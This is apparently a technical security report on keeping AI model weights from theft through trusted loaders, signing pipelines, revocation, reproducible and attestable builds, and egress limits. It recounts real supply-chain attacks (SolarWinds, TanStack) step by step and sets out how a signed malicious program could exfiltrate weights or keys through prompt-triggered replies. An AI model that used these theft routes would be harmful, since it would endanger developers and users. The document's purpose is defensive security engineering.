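Relying on a provider to secure the hypervisor requires especially strong trust. On AWS, the hypervisor also signs the virtual machines' hardware attestations, so an attacker who took it over could read the loader's memory and sign attestations for a false loader. Since May 2026, Google Cloud has let Confidential Space customers use an Intel service to verify hardware attestations independently, but they still rely on Google to guard the machines.

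### Binary Authorization for Borg

Google has run a similar control, Binary Authorization for Borg (BAB), on its own services for years. Borg is the system that schedules jobs across Google's servers. Google's description of BAB dates from May 2024, so some details may have changed.

Each job runs under the identity of a service and needs cryptographic credentials to prove that identity to other services and read their data. When someone submits a job, Borg's central controller checks with BAB whether the code and configuration meet that service's policy. The controller issues the credentials and starts the job only if they do, even when the person who submitted the job has permission to run it.

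By default, the policy requires that Google can trace the program to readable source in the proper place in the repository, and that the configuration went through the same process as code. Google says that submission to the repository "generally implies" a code review, so BAB, like a trusted loader, relies on another system's rules to ensure that the review took place.

The policy is attached to the service's identity rather than to the program, so the same program can run with few checks in a test that has no sensitive data and with strict checks in production. A key server could usefully do the same, setting separate conditions for each model's weights.

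BAB differs from hardware attestation in that a central controller decides whether a job may start, using build and source records. Google's description doesn't include a measurement from the machine that will run the job. BAB should stop an employee who submits an unreviewed job. On its own, it would probably not stop an attacker who already controls the machine and copies a running job's credentials.

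In a newer account from November, *How Google Does It*, Lees and Chuvakin (2025) say Google launches more than 4 billion containers a week, which at least shows that checks before launch can work on a very large scale. Neither account gives figures for how many jobs BAB has refused or how often employees have overridden it, so it is hard to judge how much BAB has prevented.

Lees and Chuvakin recommend several separate checks, so that an attacker who takes over one, such as the vulnerability scanner, still has to satisfy the others. Google at first only recorded violations, but its operations staff then spent their time fixing problems instead of preventing them. New projects now usually start with enforcement, after a short period of monitoring to test the rules. A trusted loader can't safely go through this monitoring period with real weights, because if it only recorded violations, it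 would still run an intruder's program and let it steal the weights. Engineers can test the rule on machines that hold a dummy model instead.

### Old versions that still pass

An old program's signature remains valid, so the acceptance rule sets a minimum version, which the developer must be able to raise when someone finds a flaw. If the minimum is built into the loader, every increase requires a new loader with a new measurement. If the minimum is in a separate signed file, an intruder can supply an older file with a lower minimum, because that file's signature also remains valid. The loader could store the highest minimum it has received, but many trusted environments lose their stored data when they restart.

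One solution is for the key server to send the current minimum with the decryption key, so that a newly started loader gets the latest value. The intruder can't change this value if the encrypted reply also carries the key server's signature. Loaders that are already running still have the old minimum, so they should have to contact the key server again every few hours and stop if they can't reach it.

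Approval must also be withdrawn from old versions of the loader that have known bugs. Suppose engineers find a bug in version 12 and install version 13 everywhere, but leave version 12 on the key server's list. An intruder can then start version 12 on a server he controls. Because its measurement is genuine and still on the list, the key server releases the keys to it. He can then use the bug to run his own code inside the trusted environment. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call this danger "Bring Your Own Vulnerable Enclave".

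Secure Boot, the check that lets a PC start only signed boot software, has failed because old, flawed software was still approved. Microsoft fixed a flaw in the Windows boot software in January 2022, but the old files kept their valid signatures and Microsoft didn't revoke them at once. In March 2023, the security company ESET reported that malware called BlackLotus carried its own copies of the old files and used them to get past Secure Boot on fully updated Windows 11 machines. Microsoft then introduced the revocation in stages, because revoking the files could also stop older recovery discs from starting.

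AWS describes the same problem for customers whose key policy relies on Secure Boot. Machines started from old images keep satisfying the policy until the customer creates a new certificate, puts it in the policy and updates the images.

Confidential Space lets a data owner set a form of minimum version. According to Google Cloud's *Confidential Space images*, Google gives its production images labels such as `LATEST`, `STABLE` and `USABLE`, and a data owner can refuse images without a chosen label. An image keeps `LATEST` for about a month, so Google advises against requiring that label for long-running work, which might outlast it. With labels, the data owner doesn't have to maintain a list of hashes, but Google decides when an image is too old.

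### Carrying out a withdrawal

What engineers have to change depends on what has gone wrong, and each remedy leaves something behind.

| Problem | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| A flaw in a program | Raise the minimum version | Loaders run the program until they receive the new minimum |
| A flaw in the loader | Remove its measurement from the policy | Running loaders keep the keys they already hold |
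| A leaked program-signing key | Make every loader reject it and re-sign the programs | Whatever the thief ran before the change |
| A leaked key to the weights | Encrypt the weights again with a new key | Old encrypted copies, which the thief can still read |

A planned upgrade can avoid an interruption. *AWS KMS Policy for TEE Auto-Unseal*, from the documentation for a small software project called Containment Chamber, gives a reasonable order: operators approve the new measurement alongside the old one, move the machines to the new release, check that they receive their keys, and then delete the old measurement. The deletion is easy to forget because the service runs without it. If each approval had an end date, a forgotten deletion would lead to an outage that somebody would notice.

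When the old loader has an urgent flaw, engineers must decide whether to delete its measurement before the new loader is ready. If they do, any machine that restarts in the meantime gets no keys. A service with 1,000 machines, of which 2% restart each day, would lose about 20 machines a day. A service can usually tolerate that loss for the several days engineers need to finish the new loader. They may still have to stop the running machines sooner, because those machines already have keys and still contain the flaw.

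Many systems encrypt the weights with a data key, then encrypt that data key with another key held by the key server. If a flawed loader leaked the data key, replacing only the key server's key achieves nothing. Engineers have to encrypt the weights again with a new data key, and even that doesn't protect a copy that a thief made earlier. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise against protecting too many copies of a model with the same key. Using different keys for different groups of machines also lets engineers cut off one group without stopping the rest.

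Containment Chamber's documentation says that AWS requires a wait of at least seven days before deleting a key, so an operator should disable a retired key straight away. Disabling usually takes effect within seconds, but it can take minutes when AWS has problems.

### Emergencies

Google lets engineers override BAB during an outage, when a fix may be ready but no colleague is awake to review it. The engineer sets an emergency flag and submits a written justification. BAB records the details of the job with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. Engineers can also use the override if BAB breaks down and blocks a legitimate job.

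At least once a day, BAB checks for running jobs that staff started this way. When it finds one that violates the policy, it notifies the owners, who have to deal with it. An attacker with an engineer's account could therefore run unreviewed code for some time, although the security team would know about it.

Apple allows no such override in Private Cloud Compute. Its design requirements rule out privileged access that could bypass the privacy guarantees, even for staff working on a severe outage, and they rule out adding such access while a server is running. Apple argues that it is very hard to limit what an administrator does once she has emergency access. She might accidentally copy users' data while backing up a failing server, and criminals try to steal administrators' accounts to get this access. Staff see only logs and measurements that Apple has specified and audited in advance.

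Apple wrote this before the system launched, so it describes the design, not how the company has handled outages. The design still has a clear drawback, because if the approved logs don't reveal a fault, engineers have to reproduce it on another machine or leave the server out of service.

Apple's approach is better for a trusted loader that handles valuable weights. Google's alert helps the company respond after unreviewed code has run, but the company can't recover a model once a thief has copied it. Neither the loader nor the key server should have an emergency flag. A developer can instead prepare for outages by keeping the previous release approved as long as it has no known security flaw, and by having two qualified reviewers on call at all hours. If neither measure solves the problem in time, the service has to stay down until a reviewed fix is ready.

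## What an attacker gains from each part of the pipeline

The loader runs whatever the pipeline signs, so an attacker who controls part of the pipeline does not need to attack the loader. The attacker gets their own program signed, and the company installs it. What they gain depends on which part they control. The table assumes that one colleague must approve each change, a build service compiles it, and a separate signing service checks the records before signing.

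| What the attacker controls | Does the signature on his program verify? | Does the loader run it? | What could still stop or reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One engineer's account | Only if a colleague approves the change | Only in that case | The reviewer, and a signing service that refuses unreviewed branches |
| Two colluding engineers | Yes | Yes | A required reviewer from another team, a delay before release, or a later audit |
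| A dependency | Yes | Yes | A minimum release age, or somebody reading the new version |
| A build machine | Yes | Yes | A fresh machine for each build, or a second build elsewhere that gives different bytes |
| The signing service | Yes, with no review or build at all | Yes, unless it also checks a provenance record signed with another key | A log of signatures, kept on another system and compared with the builds |
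| The repository administrator's account | Yes, unless the signing service checks that the review rule stayed on | Yes, with the same exception | Records of rule changes that the administrator can't edit |

The third column mostly repeats the second because the loader can check little besides the signature. The rows differ more in the evidence an attack leaves. Two colluding engineers leave their names and the malicious source code in the repository, where an investigator can find both a year later. An attacker on the build machine leaves clean source code and a malicious program. An attacker who controls the signing service may leave only a signature that matches no build, which nobody will find without comparing the list of signatures with the list of builds.

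In a variant of the attack in the first row, the attacker never logs in as the engineer. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that malware on a developer's workstation can add code to a program while she is writing it. She then submits the change in good faith and can answer her reviewer's questions about everything except the added lines. A careful reviewer should still see those lines.

Dependencies include the tools that build the program. The same whitepaper cites a 2016 conference talk on Intel's SGX whose speakers showed that utilities for building protected programs came from the vendor's website over an unencrypted connection. Anyone with enough access to the network could have altered them in transit. A dependency's maintainer can also be the attacker, as with XZ Utils.

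### SolarWinds and the swapped source file

SolarWinds sells network monitoring software. Many Fortune 500 companies and a large part of the US federal government used its Orion product, according to Krebs on Security (2021). In December 2020 the public learned that attackers had put a backdoor into Orion's updates.

By the company's own account, the attackers got into its development environment on 4 September 2019 and soon began testing whether they could add code to Orion. The tool that inserted the backdoor has a build date of 20 February 2020, according to CrowdStrike's *SUNSPOT*, a technical analysis by a security firm that helped SolarWinds investigate. The tool sat on a build server and waited for engineers to build Orion. It then worked in three steps:

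1. It replaced one source file with a version that contained the backdoor, before the compiler read the file.
2. It let the normal build compile that file with all the others.
3. It waited for the build to finish and put the original file back.

SolarWinds then signed the updates with its genuine key, and customers installed them.

The attackers took great care not to disrupt the build. The tool first checked that the original file was the version they had prepared for, because a mismatch could have made the build fail and led engineers to investigate. The attackers also suppressed compiler warnings that their code might have triggered, and included a way to stop the tool without leaving a file half replaced. CrowdStrike concludes that they understood how SolarWinds built Orion before they wrote the tool.

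Code review could not have caught this backdoor, however many engineers took part, because it was on the build server only while a build ran and never in the repository. A provenance record would not have helped much either, since it would still have listed the correct commit.

Using a fresh machine for each build would have made the SolarWinds attack harder. The attackers' tool started whenever the build server started, so it survived from one build to the next. If SolarWinds had deleted the machine after every build, the attackers would have had to infect the image from which new machines start. That is also possible, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn engineers to make sure that no malware is present when they save such an image.

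SecurityWeek reports that the attackers seem to have been interested in only a few hundred customers, to whom they sent further malicious tools. The others had a backdoor that the attackers didn't follow up. A malicious program for a trusted loader could be just as hard to notice. It could compute normal replies for every customer and do something malicious only when a prompt contained a particular phrase, so the developer's tests would find nothing unusual.

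### TanStack and the failed release jobs

The person who attacked TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, began with no access to the project, unlike the SolarWinds attackers, who had months of access to the company's systems. He used a pull request, a proposed change that anyone can send to an open-source project. On 11 May 2026 he published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages, two of each, in about six minutes. TanStack's *Postmortem*, published the same day, describes the sequence of events.

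| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 May, 17:16 | The attacker makes his own copy of the repository and renames it so that searches for copies will miss it |
| 11 May, 10:49 | He opens a pull request that claims to simplify a build. An automated job that measures package size starts without anyone's approval |
| 11:11 | He adds the malicious code, and the job runs it |
| 11:29 | The job saves a cache with tampered files in it, which the project's release job will later load |
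| 11:31 | He removes every change from the pull request and closes it |
| 19:15 | A maintainer merges an unrelated fix. The release job starts and loads the tampered cache |
| 19:20 | Malicious code in the release job publishes the first set of packages |
| 19:26 | A second release job, which another unrelated merge had started, publishes the second set |
| About 19:50 | An outside researcher reports the attack |

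One of the project's jobs required a maintainer's approval before running a stranger's code. Nobody approved it, so that job never ran. The job that measured package size didn't require approval. Its author had tried to make it safe by giving it read-only permissions, but those permissions didn't apply to the cache it shared with the release job.

By 11:31 the pull request contained no changes, so a maintainer who opened it that afternoon would have seen nothing to review. The two fixes maintainers merged that evening were harmless. The release instructions had not been modified, according to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), an advisory in a public database of software flaws. The provenance records correctly named the project's repository, main branch and release job. A signing service that checked all of these would have signed the packages.

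The attacker did leave one obvious sign, because dozens of new releases twice coincided with a release job that should have published nothing. His code broke the project's tests, so the job skipped its publishing step, as designed. The malicious code didn't need that step, because it took the job's publishing identity and sent the packages to npm itself. npm received the first packages at 19:20:39, and the job ended with the status "failure" eight seconds later. The second job ended the same way, six seconds after its packages arrived.

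TanStack had no alerts on its own releases and learned of the attack from outsiders. According to SLSA, an alert on any release from a failed job would have caught the attack within minutes. A developer with a trusted loader could easily add a similar check by comparing the signing service's log with the list of successful builds and treating any signature without a successful build as a break-in. The comparison should run on a separate system so that an attacker in the signing service can't switch it off.

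TanStack considers the broken tests lucky and says a more careful attacker, as the SolarWinds attackers were, could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. TanStack was also lucky that so many people were looking at its packages. InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* and TanStack both put the time to discovery at roughly 20 minutes, although TanStack's timeline suggests nearer 30 from the first release. Strangers could download these packages and take them apart, whereas an AI company's accelerator programs are normally private, so the company's own staff will probably have to find any malicious ones.

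Recovery took longer than discovery. At about 20:10 a maintainer removed everyone else's permission to push code, in case the attacker had also taken over their machines. By 21:00 the team had scanned all 295 of its packages, and by 21:30 it had found the cause and deleted every cache. But it couldn't withdraw most of the malicious versions, because npm doesn't let a project remove a package that others depend on. People could keep installing them until npm's staff stepped in. A developer that runs its own loaders can at least raise the minimum version itself.

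The malware meanwhile spread to more than 170 packages, including some under the names of Mistral AI and UiPath, according to SLSA. Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, was another victim, but the security firm Mandiant later found no evidence that anyone had tampered with the code Grafana delivers to its users. A malicious dependency can therefore get into a company without getting into its product, but the company has to investigate to find out whether its product was affected.

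TanStack concluded that once npm is configured to trust a release job, nobody approves individual releases, and any code that runs in the job can publish. The same lesson applies to signing. TanStack has since restricted changes to its automated jobs to core maintainers, according to heise online's *After cyberattacks*.

### The dispute over SLSA levels

Press reports said the malicious packages carried SLSA Build Level 3 records. If that were right, the attack would be a serious failure of the standard. The SLSA project replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2. That reply depends on what the attacker was able to do inside the build.

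SLSA says the attack violated three of its Level 3 rules. One build put false entries in a cache that another build used, malicious code inside a build reached the signing identity, and one build influenced a later one. A platform that enforced these rules would have blocked the route through the cache. SLSA is defending its own specification, but it seems to be right on this point, because the rule about caches describes the attack almost exactly. Anyone who had tested the platform against that rule would have found the gap.

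In its reply, SLSA concedes that the malicious packages' provenance records looked the same as those of genuine packages, and that a check for the expected builder, repository and release job would have passed. It also says that the misconfigured job, which ran an outsider's code with the project's privileges, is outside SLSA's scope. Once malicious code is running in a trusted build, no rule about the provenance record can repair the damage, because the record correctly identifies the builder, repository and job.

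Level 3 would have stopped only this route for malicious code. If the same code had arrived in a new version of a library, an isolated build would have kept it away from the signing identity but would still have run it.

The press reports were probably wrong because people inferred the level from the presence of a valid signature. For a pipeline that guards secret weights, somebody should test each approved builder's level rather than rely on the vendor's description.

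### AsyncAPI, two months later

On 14 July 2026 an attacker took about ninety minutes to publish five malicious versions of four packages from AsyncAPI, a project that makes tools for describing software interfaces. Microsoft (2026) found the same kind of weakness as at TanStack, an automated job that ran code from a stranger's pull request with the project's own privileges. Less than two hours later, somebody was using the project's bot account to push commits to branches that publish automatically. The surviving logs don't show exactly how the attacker obtained the bot's credential.

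The provenance records were again valid and accurate, but this time the commits were unauthorised, as in the Red Hat incident. A signing service that required evidence of review would have rejected them, though it would have accepted the commits at TanStack.

Someone had tested the weakness with a proof of concept on 29 April. A fix proposed on 17 May was still under review when the attack came eight weeks later. A review rule slows repairs as well as attacks, so a team that depends on one needs a way to prioritize security fixes.

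### A malicious program next to the weights

People who installed the TanStack malware risked losing the passwords and keys on their machines. An attacker who gets a trusted loader to run a malicious program is in a much better position, because the program runs where the weights and the users' text are readable. The loader's check doesn't stop the program, because its hash, signature, purpose and version are all correct.

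Hardware attestation doesn't help either, because the machine really did start the approved loader.

The isolation that protects the weights can also protect the attacker. Administrators can't read the loader's memory or attach a debugger, so they can't easily see what the program is doing. They would have to study its file on another machine, and they would first need a reason to suspect it.

The loader may still enforce some of its other rules. If it labels its buffers and limits which memory each program can reach, a malicious multiplication program can't put weights directly into a reply. But at least one program must be allowed to turn the model's results into a reply, and an attacker who can choose which program to compromise will choose that one.

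The attacker still has to get the data out. In the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the protected program can communicate only with its host machine, through one fixed channel. An attacker could open an ordinary customer account, send a prompt containing his secret phrase and receive pieces of the weights in the replies. If he also controls the host, he can copy whatever the program sends through the channel and doesn't need an account. In both cases the data has to leave the data centre over a network, unless he can enter the building and carry it out on a disk.

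### Limiting outgoing data

The developer can limit how fast data leaves, which works even when nobody knows whether a program is malicious. The limit takes advantage of the size of the weights, since the time needed to steal them is their size divided by the rate at which the thief can send them. At 10 gigabits a second, a terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes 800 seconds to send.

| Outgoing rate | Time to send 1 terabyte |
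|---|---|
| 10 gigabits a second | About 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit a second | About 2.2 hours |
| 10 megabytes a second | About 28 hours |
| 1 megabyte a second | About 11.6 days |
| 100 kilobytes a second | About 116 days |

A service that returns text can work under a low limit on outgoing data, because text is small. If one server produces 10,000 tokens a second across all its customers, at about four bytes each, its replies total 40 kilobytes a second, so a limit of 1 megabyte a second is 25 times what they need.

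An attacker can steal the weights much faster from a large service, because a signed program normally goes to every server and each copy can send a different part of the weights. At 1 megabyte a second each, 1,000 servers can send a terabyte in about 17 minutes. The developer therefore needs a limit on the total sent by all servers as well as a limit on each one.

But the total can't be lower than the service's normal traffic. In this example, the replies from 1,000 servers add up to 40 megabytes a second, and at that rate a terabyte takes about seven hours to send. Customers would complain if a thief replaced every reply with weights, so he would have to use a small share of the traffic. At 1%, the terabyte would take about 29 days.

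To catch the attacker in those 29 days, the developer has to look at who receives the data as well as how much is sent. One check compares the bytes sent to each customer with the length of the replies that customer should have received. A reply of 500 tokens is about 2 kilobytes of text, so if the server sent 2 megabytes, something is wrong. The token count must not come from the program being checked, since a malicious program would report a larger number.

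A thief can also make the model smaller before sending it. Storing each weight in four bits instead of eight halves the file, usually with some loss of quality, and cuts the transfer time from 11.6 days to 5.8. A developer that bases its limit on the model's full size will overestimate how long it has to react.

In May 2025, Anthropic said it had implemented "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the flow of data out of the environments that hold its weights. Its systems can block traffic when unusual bandwidth use suggests that someone is stealing weights. These limits would matter if the pipeline were compromised, because the company expects eventually to make them low enough that a thief would find it very hard to finish before someone detects him, even if he has "otherwise significantly compromised" its systems.

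The announcement gives no rates, so an outsider can't tell which row of the table applies. It says that to set the limits, Anthropic had to work out how data was leaving its internal systems, which also improved its ability to detect and respond to attacks. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the first implementation of the safeguards as almost certainly imperfect. In a 2026 post on its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic said it had been working to improve them since then.

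Network equipment that the pipeline doesn't control should enforce the limit, and that equipment needs its own administrators and approval process. If the same signing service also approves the equipment's settings, an attacker who takes over that service can both sign his own program and remove the limit.

A limit also only delays a theft, so somebody has to notice it before it finishes. About ten months passed between the build date of the SolarWinds tool and the public disclosure. A thief sending 1 megabyte a second would steal around 25 terabytes in that time.

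### What a limit leaves exposed

A limit on the rate of outgoing data gives users' conversations almost no protection. A 2,000-word conversation takes up about 12 kilobytes, so at 1 megabyte a second an attacker can send out more than 80 conversations every second, or about 7 million a day. Even a limit of 1 kilobyte a second, which would make the service unusable, would let one out every 12 seconds. An attacker who wants a particular lawyer's questions about one case can take them under any limit that allows the service to work.

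The key that encrypts the weights is even smaller, typically 32 bytes. A malicious program that can read the key can hide it in a single reply, and a thief who already has the encrypted weights can then decrypt the whole model on their own computers. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that thieves may take encrypted weights now and wait for a chance to decrypt them.

The loader should keep the key in memory that no program can reach, and give programs only the decrypted weights they need. The limit on outgoing data should also cover the storage that holds the encrypted weights, even though its contents are unreadable and engineers often need to copy them quickly between data centres.

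Some parts of a model are also small enough to steal. Developers often adapt a large model to a task by training a small additional set of weights, called an adapter. At 1 megabyte per second, an attacker could copy out a 100-megabyte adapter in 100 seconds. The adapter is of little use without the main model, but if the main model is public, the adapter may be the only part worth stealing.

An attacker may also want to change the model's answers rather than steal anything. A malicious program could, for example, put a subtle security flaw into the code the model writes for one chosen customer. The reply would be about as long as an unaltered one and would go to the right person, so no limit on outgoing data would catch it.

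## Making one compromised pipeline insufficient

If a developer has only one build machine, an attacker who takes it over can get a malicious program signed from clean source code, as happened at SolarWinds. The developer can reduce this risk by requiring a second system to approve each program before the loader runs it, or by recording every release where outsiders can see it. Either measure adds work to each release, and a second system helps only if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses.

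### Several builders and one hash

With a reproducible build, separate builders can compile the same source and compare hashes. Suppose a developer runs three build services, each with its own administrators, machines and signing key. The engineer's matrix-multiplication program would then reach the loader this way:

1. Each builder fetches the approved commit and checks the evidence of review for itself.
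2. Each builder compiles the program with the same pinned tools and hashes the result.
3. Each builder signs a short statement that gives the commit and the program's hash.
4. The untrusted server sends the loader one copy of the program and all three statements.
5. The loader hashes the program and runs it only if at least two builders have signed for that hash. The other conditions in the acceptance rule still apply.

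The loader should count the signatures itself. If a signing service counts them and then adds a single signature of its own, an attacker who takes over that service can skip the count.

This rule would probably have stopped the SolarWinds backdoor, because a second builder elsewhere would have compiled the original source file and produced a different hash. The rule wouldn't help if both builders loaded the same poisoned cache, like the one in the TanStack attack, because both would then build the same malicious program and their hashes would match.

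Shared weaknesses can greatly increase the chance that an attacker compromises every builder. Suppose, for illustration, that each of two builders has a 5% chance of compromise in a year. If the compromises are independent, the chance that both occur is 0.25% (0.05 × 0.05). Adding a 2% chance of an event that compromises both builders at once, such as a malicious compiler that they both use, raises the total to about 2.2% (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.0025), and nearly all of it comes from the shared event.

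| Matching builds required | Yearly risk if compromises are independent | Yearly risk with a 2% shared cause | Share of time that outages block releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 6.9% | 1% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 2.2% | 2% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.73% | 2.7% | 0.03% |
| 3 of 3 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 3% |

The last column assumes that each builder is out of service 1% of the time, independently of the others. Requiring both of two builders lets either one block a release, including an urgent security fix, and an attacker who controls one builder can do this deliberately. Requiring two of three builders seems the best choice, since it reduces security only slightly and almost eliminates the delays. However, a third builder does not address the shared cause, so a developer who can afford only one improvement should probably give the second builder a different operating system, cloud account and set of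 administrators.

The independent figures are also optimistic about a determined attacker, who will go after the second builder once he has the first.

### Why the same source gives different bytes

Builders can compare hashes only if their builds match exactly, and many builds don't. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, list the usual causes:

- The compiler writes the date and time into the program.
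- It records the full path of the folder where the build ran.
- The file system lists files in a different order, so the build processes them in a different order.
- Archives store the time and owner of each file.
- The compiler generates random identifiers.
- A tool reads memory that nothing has set to a known value.

Engineers can remove most differences between builds of the same source by fixing the clock, the build folder and the file order. Compilers for AI chips may introduce another difference, because some of them time several versions of a routine and keep the fastest, which can vary between runs. Engineers would have to choose the version once and record the choice in the reviewed source.

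Wilde and her colleagues tried to reproduce 115 software deployments for trusted execution environments, whose users depend on connecting a measurement to source code. They succeeded with 10. Most of the failures came before any technical problem arose, because 88 deployments didn't provide both the source code and a reference to compare with. Of the other 27, they reproduced seven from public documentation and three more with the developers' help.

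Small details often kept rebuilt software from matching the original. Microsoft's CCF, a framework for confidential applications, matched only after its developers supplied the folder path `/_w/CCF`. Versions of the NGINX web server and the MongoDB database generated a new certificate during every build, so their measurements could never match. Build tools such as Nix, Bazel or Yocto seem to help. Three of the seven commercial projects that used such tools were reproducible, compared with three of the 57 that didn't specify a build system. But seven projects is a small sample, and teams that choose these tools probably already care more about reproducibility.

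A developer that builds its own loader programs can make those builds reproducible more easily than an outsider could, because it has the source, the tools and the engineers who wrote the build. It could still take a long time. *Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues, 2025) reports that Debian, a Linux distribution, needed twelve years to produce its first fully reproducible image. But Debian includes a vast amount of software from other people, and a small set of accelerator programs should take much less time.

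Every stage of the build has to produce matching output. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a build often compiles a program, puts it in a container image and then packages that image for the trusted environment. A timestamp in the last stage changes the measurement even if the outputs of the first two stages match exactly.

For builds that don't match, the same whitepaper suggests binary analysis with a tool such as BinDiff, which pairs up the functions in two compiled programs and shows where they differ. An engineer could build her own copy of the loader and compare it with the released one. If 40 of 10,000 functions differ, she has 40 to examine. But an attacker could hide his change in a function that already differs for harmless reasons. The result also depends on her judgement, so the loader can't use it as an automatic check. This is reasonable for a loader that changes twice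 a year but impractical for programs that change every day.

Rebuilding also requires the verifier to have all the build tools and about as much computing power as the original builder. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) instead considers a mathematical proof that a specific compiler produced a given program from given source code. Others could check the proof without compiling anything. Hugenroth and his colleagues describe such proofs in general as relying on heavy and slow cryptography, so they are probably not yet an option for large accelerator programs.

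### A compiler that adds its own code

Builders that use the same compiler share whatever is wrong with it. In his Turing Award lecture of 1984, the computer scientist Ken Thompson described how an attacker could hide malicious code in a compiler and leave no trace of it in any source file. Hugenroth and colleagues trace the idea back to a US Air Force report of 1974. The attack takes three steps:

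1. The attacker changes the compiler's source so that, whenever it compiles the login program, it adds a secret password.
2. He makes a second change, so that whenever the compiler compiles itself, it adds both changes to the new copy.
3. He compiles this source once, installs the resulting compiler, and removes both changes from the source.

The source of the compiler and the login program is now clean, so reviewers can read all of it and find nothing. But the installed compiler still adds the password to the login program, and still passes on both changes when engineers use it to rebuild the compiler. A compiler in a loader's pipeline could do the same to the program that writes replies. Three builders who compiled the reviewed source with that compiler would get the same malicious bytes and sign for them.

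David Wheeler's diverse double-compiling technique uses one compiler to test another. Suppose engineers suspect that their copy of Clang, a widely used compiler, has been compromised. They have the source code it should have been built from, as well as GCC, a compiler with a separate history.

1. They compile Clang's source with GCC. The result has different bytes from their usual Clang, because GCC writes different instructions, but it should behave the same way.
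2. They use this new Clang to compile Clang's source again.
3. They compile the same source with the suspect Clang and compare the result with that of step 2.

The two results come from the same source and from compilers that should behave identically, so they should match to the last byte. If the suspect Clang contains Thompson's trick, it passes the trick on in step 3, and the comparison fails. A match means Clang corresponds to its source, unless GCC contains the same trick. GCC can have other faults, as long as an attacker hasn't prepared it to attack Clang.

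The method works only if Clang's build is reproducible. Hugenroth and his colleagues add that it doesn't specify where to find a trustworthy second compiler or a safe machine to run the test on. The Bootstrappable Builds project works on the compiler problem by building up modern tools from very small starting programs.

An accelerator compiler is usually an ordinary program built with another compiler, such as Clang. A developer who has the accelerator compiler's source code can test Clang and then use it to rebuild the accelerator compiler. If the chip's maker supplies only the compiled program, the developer can't do this and has to trust the maker.

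### Builds inside a trusted execution environment

Hugenroth and his colleagues propose attestable builds for software that is hard to make reproducible. A builder runs the build once inside a trusted execution environment instead of repeating it elsewhere, and the hardware signs a statement of the build's inputs and outputs.

1. A fresh virtual machine starts inside the protected environment from a public image whose measurement anyone can work out.
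2. A small supervising program starts a sandbox for the build.
3. The sandbox downloads the source and reports the commit's hash to the supervising program, which accepts this hash only once.
4. The sandbox runs the build and reports the finished program's hash.
5. The supervising program requests a hardware attestation that covers the image's measurement, the commit's hash and the program's hash.
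6. The builder publishes the hardware attestation in a transparency log and destroys the machine.

The sandbox is necessary because a build runs code from the repository, including scripts that could be malicious. Hardware attestation covers only the software the machine started, so a malicious script that got into the supervising program could change the recorded commit hash afterwards. Recording the hash before any repository code runs, and refusing to record a second one, prevents this.

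The researchers tested a prototype on AWS's Nitro Enclaves with eleven pieces of software, including the Linux kernel, Clang and five Debian packages that Debian had not managed to make reproducible.

| Setup | Time to build all eleven | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox on an ordinary machine | 1 hour 22 minutes | – |
| Standard sandbox in the protected environment | 1 hour 34 minutes | 14% |
| Hardened sandbox in the protected environment | 2 hours 14 minutes | 62% |

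Starting the protected machine added about 42 seconds to each build, a delay developers can avoid by keeping some machines ready. Projects typically had to change fewer than ten lines of their build instructions. For a loader's pipeline, the hardened sandbox seems worth the extra time, since lengthening a build from 10 minutes to 16 delays a release far less than human review does.

The main drawback is that everyone now has to trust the hardware and its maker. The design assumes that nobody can forge a hardware attestation, but the physical attacks of autumn 2025 forged them on some Intel systems. An attacker who can forge an attestation can claim that any program came from the reviewed commit. Hugenroth and his colleagues say that if a signing key leaks from one type of processor, developers can reject everything built on that type and rebuild on newer machines. This is a sound way to recover,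 but it doesn't protect weights that a thief has already copied.

They also suggest combining attestable builds with reproducible builds. If three protected builders use hardware from three different manufacturers and all produce the same bytes, a verifier can rely on the result as long as at least one manufacturer is trustworthy, without knowing which. Requiring the build to be reproducible gives up the convenience that made attestable builds attractive, but the combination removes a cause of failure that ordinary builders may unknowingly share.

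A verifier must also know which measurement belongs to a genuine builder image, or an attacker could present their own image. Hugenroth and his colleagues recommend a reproducible build for the first builder image but left it for future work. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes a Confidential.ai product whose builder image is reproducible, so anyone can rebuild it from public source and get the correct measurement. Engineers then only have to make one image reproducible, rather than every program.

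A trusted loader would need more code to check these records itself. It might be simpler for a key server to release a signing key only to a machine that has started the approved builder image. The supervising program would sign each finished program with that key, and the loader would check an ordinary signature. The key server's policy would then need the same protection as the policy that guards the weights.

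### Transparency logs

Several builders can agree on a program and still sign it in secret. An attacker with enough of their signing keys can sign a malicious program and run it on one server without leaving a public trace. A transparency log prevents this secrecy if the loader refuses any program that isn't in the log.

The log arranges its entries in a tree of hashes. With eight entries, it hashes each one, then keeps hashing the results in pairs until a single hash remains. The operator signs this last hash, called the root, which depends on every entry.

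An **inclusion proof** shows that an entry is in the log. Suppose the engineer's program is entry 3 of eight. The operator supplies three hashes, one for entry 4, one for entries 1 and 2 together, and one for entries 5 to 8. The loader hashes entry 3, combines the result with each of these in turn, and compares the final hash with the signed root. The proof grows slowly with the size of the log. For a million entries, it contains about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes, which the untrusted server can send with the program.

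A **consistency proof** shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose a monitor saved the root last week, when the log had four entries, and the log now has eight. To prove that the first four are unchanged, the operator supplies the hash for entries 5 to 8. The monitor combines it with the saved root and should get the new root. If someone had altered or deleted an old entry, the result would not match the new root.

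A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show one to the loader and the other to the monitors. Each log would pass both checks. The usual defence is independent witnesses, who sign a root only after checking that it extends the last one they signed. If the loader requires signatures from several witnesses, the operator can't show it a private version of the log without their help.

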